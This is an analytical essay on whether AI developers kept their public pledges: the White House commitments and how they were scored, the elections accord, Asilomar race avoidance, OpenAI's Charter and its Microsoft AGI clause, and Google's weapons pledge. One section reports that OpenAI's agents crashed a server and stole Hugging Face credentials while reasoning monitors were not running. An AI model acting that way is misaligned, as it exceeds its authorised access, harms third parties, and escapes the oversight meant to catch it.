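2. They decided what would count as a new bounty. It had to be open to people outside the company, cover the flagship model and come with enough public information to show how it worked. A general company-wide programme didn't count.
3. They decided borderline cases. Anthropic's invitation-only bounty passed. Scale AI's prize pool for difficult exam questions did not, because it didn't reward people for reporting weaknesses.
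4. They decided how explicit the evidence had to be. Salesforce credited itself with keeping this commitment through its bug bounty, but it earned no points because it hadn't specified that the bounty covered its AI systems.

Splitting the sentence is the most questionable of these choices. The promise contains the word "or", so a company that did only one of the two things kept it, but the scorers gave such a company one point out of two. Five companies, including Google, Meta and Amazon, scored 50% this way. If either act had earned full marks, the average for this commitment would have been 50% instead of 34%, with eight companies still at zero.

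### Amazon's ten missing points

Amazon earned 20 of the 30 points. The scorers published a reason for each decision, so the ten missing points can be sorted by what they show.

Amazon plausibly broke its commitment on public reporting, the only one of the eight in which companies promised to publish information about their conduct. The commitment calls for companies to publish the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon described its testing methods for Nova but not the results. Amazon could reply that Nova fell outside the commitment's scope, which is ambiguous. OpenAI, the top scorer, lost a point under the same commitment because it had published prohibited uses but no appropriate ones, although the companies had promised to report both.

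Amazon seems to have lost two points because the rubric was strict. It missed the point for bounties, although it had already added generative AI to its existing bounty programme. It also missed the point for supporting AI research on society's greatest challenges. Amazon provides services to businesses that use AI to develop drugs and save energy, but the scorers excluded work done for commercial gain, a condition that isn't in the commitment. It's hard to see how they applied that condition, since they gave the same point to OpenAI for working with the company Color Health on cancer care, and to Palantir for a partnership with Tree Energy Solutions.

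The scorers withheld five other points because they found no evidence on subjects such as outside testing and insider threats. They withheld the last two points because the evidence they found was insufficient. For example, Amazon described tests for several kinds of risk but not for self-replication.

Amazon may have done some of these things without publishing them. Four weeks after the cut-off, Amazon (2025) told the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, that it had worked with other companies on methods for testing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This might have helped it earn the point it missed for outside testing, though developing methods together is not the same as letting outsiders attack the model.

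Other companies also judged themselves more kindly than the scorers did. Meta counted publishing its models' capabilities and limitations as information sharing. Wang and colleagues counted this towards public reporting but required information sharing to go beyond public disclosure. Their reading is better, because Meta's would make the commitment on sharing add very little to the one on reporting. In its reply to the Brennan Center, from the same month as Amazon's, Google offered another pledge, its signature of the Seoul commitments, as evidence of information sharing. On protecting model weights, Google described its secure infrastructure and a new industry coalition but didn't mention an insider-threat programme, which the commitment requires.

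The scorers were sometimes lenient too. They gave every company a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, while noting that end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, so a high score doesn't show that a company kept its promises overall.

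### Companies with no frontier model to protect

Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, the lowest average in any category, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points each out of three. Wang and colleagues accept that security is a good reason for companies not to disclose details here. But they point out that for each of the three indicators, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

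But some of the signatories mostly don't develop models. The clearest case is Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. One set of the paper's figures gives Palantir zero for protecting model weights. The other gives it all three points by default because, to the authors' knowledge, it is not a frontier developer. Changing the zero to full marks raises the average from 17% to 23% and cuts the number of zeros from 11 to 10. Neither score is satisfactory, because a zero suggests that Palantir failed to protect weights it doesn't have, and full marks rank it above OpenAI and Anthropic at protecting them.

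The same problem explains much of the 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images. Many companies earned all four points because their flagship models produce neither. In the more generous set of figures, 7 of Palantir's 14 points are defaults of one kind or the other.

Scale AI tests other developers' models before release, which is close to the purpose of the commitment on testing, but it got no point for internal testing because the scorers found no such tests of its own product, Donovan. The commitment on model weights covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, but the model chosen for Meta, its flagship Llama 3.3, had weights that anyone could download. Meta could have broken that promise only before Llama 3.3's release, or with some other model.

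### Silence as failure

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (February 2025) reviewed a different pledge, the AI Elections Accord. Twenty-seven AI companies and social media platforms had signed the accord at a security conference in Munich a year earlier, making eight commitments against deceptive AI content in elections.

The reviewers used three sets of self-reports: replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, updates on the accord's website that September, and replies to the Brennan Center's own request in December, which 12 companies answered. They took the companies' claims as true and rated how fully and specifically each report covered the commitments. A company could therefore get different ratings for the same conduct. On public education, Google got a partial rating for its website update, which mentioned support for "media literacy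 efforts", and a full rating for its letter to Warner, which gave details, including €25 million for media literacy. The final table used each company's best rating on each commitment.

A company that sent no report received the lowest rating on every commitment that applied to it. This rating is "failure to report/no progress" in the Brennan Center's main text but "Commitment not met" in the Brennan Center (2025) score sheets, sometimes with "No submission" as the only reason. Missing reports accounted for 65.5% of these ratings, and reports that left out a commitment accounted for the other 34.5%, according to the appendix (Brennan Center, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI*, 2025). Anthropic, for instance, covered seven of the eight commitments in its letter to Warner and got "not met" for public education, which it hadn't addressed.

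There is a good argument for counting silence against a company, because it could otherwise protect its record by publishing nothing. Wang and colleagues add that the companies made their commitments publicly and say they support transparency. Companies have also been quiet about whether their pledges still stand. As Donald Trump prepared to return to office, FedScoop reported that only a handful were commenting publicly on whether they were sticking to the White House commitments.

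But this argument only justifies calling a promise unverified. Calling it unmet requires evidence about what the company did. Silence is direct evidence of a breach only where the company promised to disclose information, as in the White House commitment on reporting and the elections accord's commitment on transparency. For other commitments, a separate "no evidence" rating would keep pressure on companies without making unproven accusations. The Brennan Center already had a "not applicable" rating, which it used for the chip designer Arm on commitments about content policies, and this is fairer than either of the two treatments of Palantir.

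### Why graders of the same company disagree

Wang and colleagues put OpenAI one point ahead of Anthropic, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic higher. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

The two rankings cover different dates and measure different things. On the first six White House commitments, Anthropic earned 22 of 23 points and OpenAI 20. OpenAI overtook it on the last two, earning 5 of 7 points to Anthropic's 2, partly for its privacy documentation, an AI course for teachers and the cancer project. None of these would add much to a company's score in an index that focuses on how companies manage dangerous technology.

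The index also grades companies on their conduct, whatever they have promised, so a poor grade may involve no broken promise. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and none got above a C− for existential safety, the management of risks to humanity's survival. The nine include xAI and DeepSeek, which never signed the White House commitments. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, told Krishan that even if Anthropic's model had made a mistake in a military strike, "it's not against the red lines" that the company had set itself.

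The evidence also differs. Fortune (2025) reported that the previous edition's reviewers used survey answers from five of the eight companies along with public material. Wang and colleagues would not have counted unpublished survey answers.

Researchers who grade safety frameworks assess the text of a company's policy. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grades from A to F on seven criteria with 21 indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses 65 weighted criteria to compare twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A company that ignores an excellent framework could therefore get a higher grade than one that fully follows a weak framework.

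Some disagreements are about facts. In mid-2024 Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded issues with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for bounties and noted that it had expanded the programme to include them. Unless the programme changed between the two assessments, one is wrong, and the programme's rules on each date would show which.

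Stein-Perlman read the wording more leniently. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments because the language on bounties, for example, was so vague that a programme with many exclusions "arguably complies". He required only the minimum in the text, whereas Wang and colleagues added conditions to make each promise meaningful. This helps explain how his "most" and their 52% can describe many of the same companies.

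### What the scorers recommend

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to policymakers. The first is to word commitments precisely, stating each one's goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it. The details could go in an appendix to keep the main text readable. Wang and colleagues specified these details themselves for the 2023 commitments, but only after the companies had signed, so a company can fairly object that it never agreed to their conditions.

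The researchers also want commitments written for particular companies or roles in the supply chain. Their template is a set of White House commitments from 2024 on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. Under such a scheme, Palantir would have had no duty to protect frontier model weights.

Finally, the public should be able to verify whether companies keep their commitments. A company could publish a report after six months on what it had done about each commitment, including what it would not have done without it. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. If companies were required to report, scorers would also know how to treat silence, because a company that published nothing would have broken a promise.

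Because a report can still be wrong, the Brennan Center also wants signatories to pay into a common fund for independent audits, overseen by a board of experts from universities and civil society, so that no company chooses or pays its own auditor.

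## Have AI developers broken their promises not to race?

Critics who accuse AI developers of racing usually cite a principle from Asilomar in 2017 or a clause in OpenAI's Charter of 2018. The Asilomar principle is about cutting corners on safety, and OpenAI promised to leave the race only in favour of a rival that meets several conditions, so neither text bans racing in general. There is good evidence that OpenAI, at least, has cut corners. Whether it has broken its promise depends mostly on what "value-aligned" and "before we do" mean, and the company has said little about either.

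### Asilomar principle 5

The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is titled "Race Avoidance", but its text is narrower: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Two companies that release models as fast as they can, but test each one thoroughly, are racing without violating this principle. The document could have opposed racing itself, as it does in principle 18, which says an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided".

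The duty applies to "teams" jointly, which makes it hard to assign blame. If one developer offers to share its safety tests and another refuses, the second has clearly failed to cooperate. But if both join an industry forum and then shorten their testing, it's unclear which of them, if either, broke the principle. Many of the signatories have no say over their employer's testing. The accusation of breaking a promise makes more sense against signatories who run companies, such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

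Because the principle names no safety standard, a critic has to choose one. The critic could compare a developer's conduct with its competitors' conduct, with its own policies, or with what it would have done without competitors. The last comparison best fits the principle's purpose, but nobody can observe what the developer would have done.

People saw some of these problems at the time. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) collected reactions to the principle for the Future of Life Institute. Susan Craw, an AI professor, expected it to be "quite difficult to police" unless people accepted it. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought that competition was good but an arms race was bad, and that developers would need a shared culture before they could cooperate. Conn also quoted Musk, one of the best-known signatories, as saying in the year the principles came out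 that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor would otherwise crush them.

### The case against the signatories, and the reply

The best evidence for the accusation comes from the developers' own staff. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

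These are general judgements, and a critic also needs particular decisions. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models provides several. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates that began in opposition to OpenAI's restructuring, assembled a timeline, largely from the company's own disclosures:

- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
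- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.
- OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the tests involved.
- The agents went on to steal credentials from Hugging Face, and about a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had previously stressed the importance of monitoring models that it uses internally, but it fell short of that practice. Critics can use its earlier recommendation as the baseline that principle 5 lacks.

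It is harder to show that competition was the reason. A team under pressure to release a model might resume testing after three days, but a team with no rivals might do the same because it misjudged the danger. Internal messages about deadlines or a rival's plans would help distinguish the two cases.

The signatories' best reply rests on the word "cooperate" in principle 5. The leading developers share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, and most of them have signed joint commitments. OpenAI argued in 2019 that developers cooperate "not by ceasing to compete" but by taking appropriate precautions, which each is more likely to do if it trusts the others to do the same. If so, companies can compete as hard as they like and still keep the principle, as long as the precautions hold.

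Developers can also point to some restraint. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face breach and delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety tests. In September 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described the two companies' agreement on slowing down as a rare moment, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, said the country could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

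Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was less impressed, and Curi and colleagues report that he pointed to a long history of technology companies saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. The reply also addresses only part of the accusation, because even if a company can't slow the whole industry by itself, no rival prevented OpenAI from running its own monitors.

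The evidence that OpenAI cut corners is fairly strong, but the evidence that developers refused to cooperate is weak. Principle 5 combines the two without stating how much cooperation is enough, and OpenAI as a company never signed it. OpenAI's conduct arguably went against the purpose of the principle, but it would be hard to show that any particular signatory broke it.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

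OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it is more specific about who must do what. The promise applies when "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI made it out of concern that developers nearing AGI would race one another and leave too little time for safety.

The first condition is that the project be value-aligned. The Charter doesn't identify the values, though the obvious candidate is OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI has tended to describe its rivals as failing this test. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, warned that without more capital the organisation would have lost to "far better funded for-profit enterprises" with no commitment to safe and beneficial AI. The letter named xAI,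 Meta and Google among the well-funded competitors. Anthropic is harder for OpenAI to dismiss because it is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) whose purpose is very close to OpenAI's mission.

The project must also be safety-conscious, which more naturally refers to how seriously it takes the problem of safety than to whether it has solved it. By Pachocki's account no lab has solved it, and a condition that nobody could meet would make the promise empty. It seems fair to ask instead whether the rival is at least as careful as OpenAI. Anthropic has a decent claim to be, since it has received better grades than OpenAI in the AI Safety Index, though Coxon would presumably say that neither company qualifies as safety-conscious.

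OpenAI's suggested trigger for "close to building AGI", a better-than-even chance within two years, is only an example and doesn't bind the company to that number. It also refers to the rival's own chance of building AGI, which is different from the chance that anyone will. If a forecaster puts the chance of anyone building AGI within two years at 60%, a particular rival has a better-than-even chance only if it succeeds in more than five-sixths of the cases in which anyone does.

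The words "before we do" have two readings, because "do" can stand for "come close" or "build AGI". On the narrow reading, the rival must get close to AGI while OpenAI is still some way off, so the duty would never arise in a tight race. On the broad reading, the rival only has to get close before OpenAI has built AGI, so the duty could arise even if OpenAI were level or slightly ahead. The broad reading fits the stated worry better, since companies are most likely to skimp on precautions when they are almost level. But it would sometimes require OpenAI to give way to a rival that was behind it, and OpenAI probably didn't mean to promise that.

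Leaving the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" gives OpenAI considerable room to decide what assistance involves, and a rival could refuse its help or its terms. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors not to compete, could also complicate such a deal. But none of this would excuse OpenAI from its promise to stop competing, which it can do without anyone's agreement.

The Charter also has a clause on technical leadership, which says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". OpenAI's lawyers quoted this in their 2025 letter to explain why the company had to keep up with its rivals. The two clauses conflict only if OpenAI treats leadership as something it may never give up, rather than something it should maintain until the conditions for stopping hold.

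### The March 2026 argument that OpenAI should stop

In March 2026, critics used Sam Altman's forecasts and public rankings of AI models to argue that the trigger condition already held. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. AGI is more likely than not within two years, as Altman's own forecasts imply.
2. Rankings that place rivals' models above OpenAI's show that at least one rival is as close to AGI as OpenAI, or closer.
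3. That rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious.
4. The Charter still binds OpenAI.

If all four are true, OpenAI should have stopped competing.

The first premise was plausible but went slightly beyond the evidence. Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term. That term ends in January 2029, almost three years after the argument appeared, so AGI could arrive on Altman's schedule but outside the two-year window. In October 2025 he announced a goal of having a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. That date falls within the window, but he admitted OpenAI might miss the goal, and such a system might not meet the Charter's definition of AGI.

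It would be a poor defence for OpenAI to say that its chief executive's forecasts are partly salesmanship. A company that tells investors and the public that AGI is near can hardly ignore the same forecasts when they would put it at a disadvantage.

The second premise is weaker. Rankings compare released models, usually by users' votes or test scores, and the order can change with the next release. They leave out unreleased models and don't measure which company is closest to AGI. According to Curi and colleagues, OpenAI revealed in September 2026 that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A rival's lead in March may have reflected only what each company had chosen to release.

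How much this matters depends on how one reads "before we do". On the narrow reading, critics needed to show that a rival was clearly ahead, which they could not do with rankings. On the broad reading, they needed to show only that a rival was close, and rankings that put several companies near one another are reasonable evidence of that if OpenAI itself was close.

Forecasts and rankings measure capabilities, so they have no bearing on the third premise, that a particular rival deserves help. Critics must show that separately. There is a reasonable case for Anthropic, but OpenAI never agreed to a test that Anthropic could pass. OpenAI could deny this premise more easily than the others without contradicting anything its leaders had said about AGI.

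On the public evidence of March 2026, OpenAI may have broken the clause, but the critics' argument did not show that it had. Their complaint about OpenAI's silence was stronger. A company that expected AGI soon and took this promise seriously would have had good reason to say which projects might qualify and who was estimating their chances.

Statements from OpenAI's leaders have since strengthened the first premise but made the whole clause harder to apply. Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I think we're there," but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6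 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes this as Brockman's personal belief.

If Brockman is right, no rival can now come close to AGI before OpenAI does, and the duty can no longer arise on either reading, though any breach in March would still be a breach. If he is wrong, the clause still applies, and the forecasts of OpenAI's own leaders are a strong reason to think the two-year window is open.

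OpenAI's leaders also seem to have changed their minds about competition. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They also write that, from a commercial perspective, competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". In 2018 OpenAI treated competition near AGI as a danger and offered to reduce it by joining forces with a rival, which would put more power in one project. Both positions are defensible, but it is hard to hold the newer one and still intend to keep the older promise.

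### Did the promise survive OpenAI's restructuring?

The fourth premise, that the Charter still binds OpenAI, depends on the company's legal structure. Until October 2025, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm. Under the arm's operating agreement, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, its duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI then turned the arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

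The Delaware and California documents both mention OpenAI's Charter, but they word its role differently. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the new company as "using the principles" in the Charter to carry out its mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A duty to publish is easy to check, but OpenAI could comply with it while ignoring a rival that met all the Charter's conditions for OpenAI to stop competing. A lawyer arguing that the California text also requires OpenAI to act on the Charter would have to rely on the descriptive clause that begins with "which".

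Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) nevertheless counted the stop-and-assist promise as preserved, and quoted a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But it added that the promise isn't in the new company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

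Unlike the Charter, the California agreement provides for an adjudicator, since disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. But the parties are OpenAI and the attorney general, so the agreement does not itself give a rival or a member of the public a way to enforce the promise. A judge would also have to interpret the same undefined words as everyone else.

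Another paragraph of the agreement might help more than the one about the Charter. On "safety and security issues", it requires the new company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The stop-and-assist promise appears in the Charter under "Long-term safety", so an attorney general could argue that deciding whether to stop competing is a safety issue, and that the directors may not refuse to stop because it would cost shareholders money. OpenAI could reply that this is a decision about business strategy. The agreement does not settle the point, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

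The agreement also leaves unclear whether it covers later changes to the Charter. It refers to the Charter "as published at" a web address, which could mean the text of October 2025 or any later version. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission, but the notice paragraph does not mention the Charter. The question has not come up so far. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published that April omit the promise, but Not For Private Gain found in September that the Charter was still online with the promise intact. The group asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it remained committed, and to describe any steps it had taken to prepare.

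The promise kept some legal force, but less than it had under the operating agreement. California could probably sue OpenAI for removing the Charter from its website, but it would have a much harder time making OpenAI stop competing.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

OpenAI used the same term, AGI, in its contracts with Microsoft, its largest early investor, and a great deal of money depended on it. The developer Simon Willison traces the wording over the years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI.

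The Charter's definition, systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", was too loose for this purpose. It left open how much work counts as "most" and whether a system must do it as cheaply as a person. In a 2023 agreement that The Information later reported, the companies instead agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

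This was more specific than the Charter, but it measured profits rather than how well a system did people's jobs. A system could outperform people at most jobs and still earn its owner little, for example because rivals sold equally good systems cheaply. The test also still required judgement, because somebody would have to estimate a system's "ability" to generate the profits before the money came in.

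OpenAI's published account of its structure left the decision on whether it had reached AGI to the nonprofit's board. This was an awkward arrangement for Microsoft, because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration. In October 2025 the companies therefore added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Several of Microsoft's benefits depended on the panel's verdict:

- Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI.
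- It kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with it until the panel verified AGI.

This gave the contract a party to make the claim (OpenAI), a panel to judge it and known consequences. The stop-and-assist clause has none of these, although a similar panel could have judged whether a rival was close to AGI. The two differ probably because Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and could insist on a check. Nobody who might benefit from the Charter's promise had a say when OpenAI wrote it.

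The panel never had to rule in public. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April they changed the terms that had depended on it. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and now runs through 2032. OpenAI will keep making revenue-share payments through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) also concluded that the "until AGI" condition was gone. The companies agreed on dates and a cap without resolving what AGI meant, so the payments no longer depend on its definition.

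Brockman confirmed this reading at the Astra briefing in September. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term that OpenAI could now use without any downside. But the Charter still uses it as a condition for leaving the race. A formal declaration would no longer trigger a review by Microsoft's panel, and OpenAI could then argue that its duty to stop competing with a rival had lapsed.

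## Did Google break its pledge on weapons and surveillance?

In 2018 Google promised not to build or deploy AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, and in 2025 a former employee told a US regulator that it had broken this promise. The accusation rests on a single customer-support request from July 2024. The public facts about the request don't show a breach, mainly because nobody has established what the customer was using the AI for. But Google's defence is also weak, because it relies on a minimum size that the pledge didn't contain. Microsoft and Anthropic wrote comparable limits into their terms with military customers, and in those disputes it was easier to see what each company had done about its limit.

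### From Project Maven to a list of exclusions

Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage "as part of targeting workflows", according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*, and dozens resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June 2018 Pichai published the AI Principles, which he called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". An article by Kelleher (2018) published the same day described the pledge as vague in its headline, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

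Google introduced the exclusions with the words "we will not design or deploy AI in the following application areas". The two that matter here have qualifiers:

- **Weapons:** weapons and similar technologies, if their "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
- **Surveillance:** technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".

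The word "principal" excludes technologies that only occasionally contribute to injury, and "directly" excludes more distant help, such as payroll software for an army. The surveillance clause permits any surveillance that respects internationally accepted norms, but does not define them. Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

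Neither list mentions analysing drone footage, the work that had started the protest. The later complaint was about the same kind of work. The weapons clause arguably covered Maven if its job was to find targets, but the word "directly" arguably exempted it if it only sorted footage for human analysts. Google could have settled this in one sentence by saying whether it would accept such a contract again.

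### The support request of July 2024

In August 2025, the former employee complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. The Washington Post made the complaint public on 1 February 2026 in *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026).

According to internal documents included in the complaint, the request came from an Israel Defense Forces (IDF) email address. The name on it matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complaint describes as an IDF contractor. The user wanted Google's Gemini model to more reliably identify objects such as drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Google's cloud staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. A second Google employee, who allegedly worked on the IDF's account, received a copy of the request. After several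 messages, the user said the problem had resolved itself.

The complaint connects the footage to Israel's operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence for this. It also argues that Google misled investors, because the company had included its principles in federal filings.

Google denies breaking its principles. A spokesperson said staff had answered "a general use question" with standard help-desk information, as they would for any customer. The account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, which Google considers too little for any meaningful use.

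The SEC declined to comment to The Washington Post. The agency doesn't publish complaints, and a complaint doesn't automatically lead to an investigation, so outsiders can't infer anything from its refusal to comment.

### Does answering a support request count as deploying AI?

The pledge clearly bound Google, and it was in force at the time according to The Washington Post, which reports that Google removed the exclusions only in February 2025. An undated version of Google's text contains both exclusions and the warning that "this list may evolve". It is less clear what the pledge prohibited.

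The more reasonable reading of the pledge seems to be that Google deploys AI in an area when it knowingly supplies AI for use there. Google could say that the customer deployed Gemini and that its own staff only answered a question, but customers run most of the applications on a cloud service, so on that reading the pledge would hardly have limited Google's cloud business. The support request is evidence of what Google knew, because the staff could see a military address and a list of objects that included soldiers. Saying that they helped "as we would for any customer" is an awkward defence, because Google had promised to treat some uses differently.

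The critic must also show that the use fell under the weapons clause. Gemini's principal purpose is not to cause injury, and if the clause is only about the model itself, no general-purpose model could violate it. But the words "or implementation" suggest that the particular application counts too. The application here could have been choosing targets, warning troops about approaching drones, or just testing the software. Choosing targets would probably violate the clause, and warning troops probably wouldn't. The documents described by the Post don't show which it was, and Google may not know.

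#### Whose norms?

Google also never identified the norms its surveillance clause refers to. In September 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked Google how it was keeping this promise in its work for Israel. EFF's *Transparency in Due Diligence and Risk Assessment for Project Nimbus* (2024) cited two other texts Google had accepted, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the principles of the Global Network Initiative. Both are sensible places to look for norms, but the provisions EFF cited are mostly instructions for companies to assess and reduce harm to human rights, and they don't specify which surveillance is unacceptable.

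EFF was concerned about surveillance of civilians and about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon won with Israel's government in 2021. Surveillance of civilians would be a stronger basis for an accusation than the support request, because armies routinely watch for enemy soldiers and vehicles, and no widely accepted norm forbids that. But EFF had to ask Google which ministries had access and which services they received, so it could not show a breach.

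Google had previously denied that its work for the Israeli government was aimed at "military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". A request about recognising soldiers, sent from a military address, is hard to reconcile with that statement, even if it didn't violate the pledge.

#### Is there a minimum size?

Google mentioned the size of a use in the seventh of its objectives, but not in the exclusions. That objective lists factors for evaluating the likely uses of a technology, including whether the use "will have significant impact" and whether Google is providing general-purpose tools or developing custom solutions. Both factors favour Google in this case. But Google introduced the exclusions as applying "in addition to the above objectives", so they are better read as applying to uses of any size.

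Spending is also a poor measure of use. The Post found that one of Google's video services tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. Including the free minutes, $200 would cover about 39 hours of video. That is very little for an army's drone operations but enough for a trial, and even a trial of a system for finding targets would arguably violate the clause.

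#### Who could decide?

Google applied the principles through an internal ethics review process. The former employee called the process "robust" for other projects but alleged that Google had a double standard on Israel and Gaza. The Post doesn't mention whether anyone reviewed the CloudEx account. The SEC could rule on whether Google misled investors, which is a different question from whether it broke the pledge.

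The former employee's case would be much stronger with evidence that the footage was used to select targets. Google could publish its full exchange with the customer, which would show how routine the help was.

### Asilomar principle 18 has nobody to break it

Google's pledge at least made one company responsible for its own products. Principle 18 of the Asilomar AI Principles states only that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", without naming a government, company or researcher who must avoid it.

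It is hard to show that a signatory has broken the principle, because an arms race takes at least two participants and each can say it is responding to the other. The principle doesn't forbid the weapons themselves, so if a signatory designed an autonomous weapon, critics could say only that it had made a race more likely. If several states did start racing to build such weapons, the signatories' hope would clearly have failed, but that wouldn't show that any particular signatory had broken the principle. Under Google's pledge, by contrast, a single product could have been a breach, whatever competitors were doing.

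### Microsoft's terms of service and the Israeli military

Microsoft's standard terms of service prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It can be unclear whether surveillance counts as "mass", but an accuser doesn't first have to identify an international norm that it violates, as they would under Google's pledge.

In May 2025, after employees and members of the public had raised concerns about Gaza, Microsoft (2025) reported that its first review had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had failed to comply with the terms. The finding was based on an internal review and on fact-finding by an outside firm, which included interviews with dozens of employees. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

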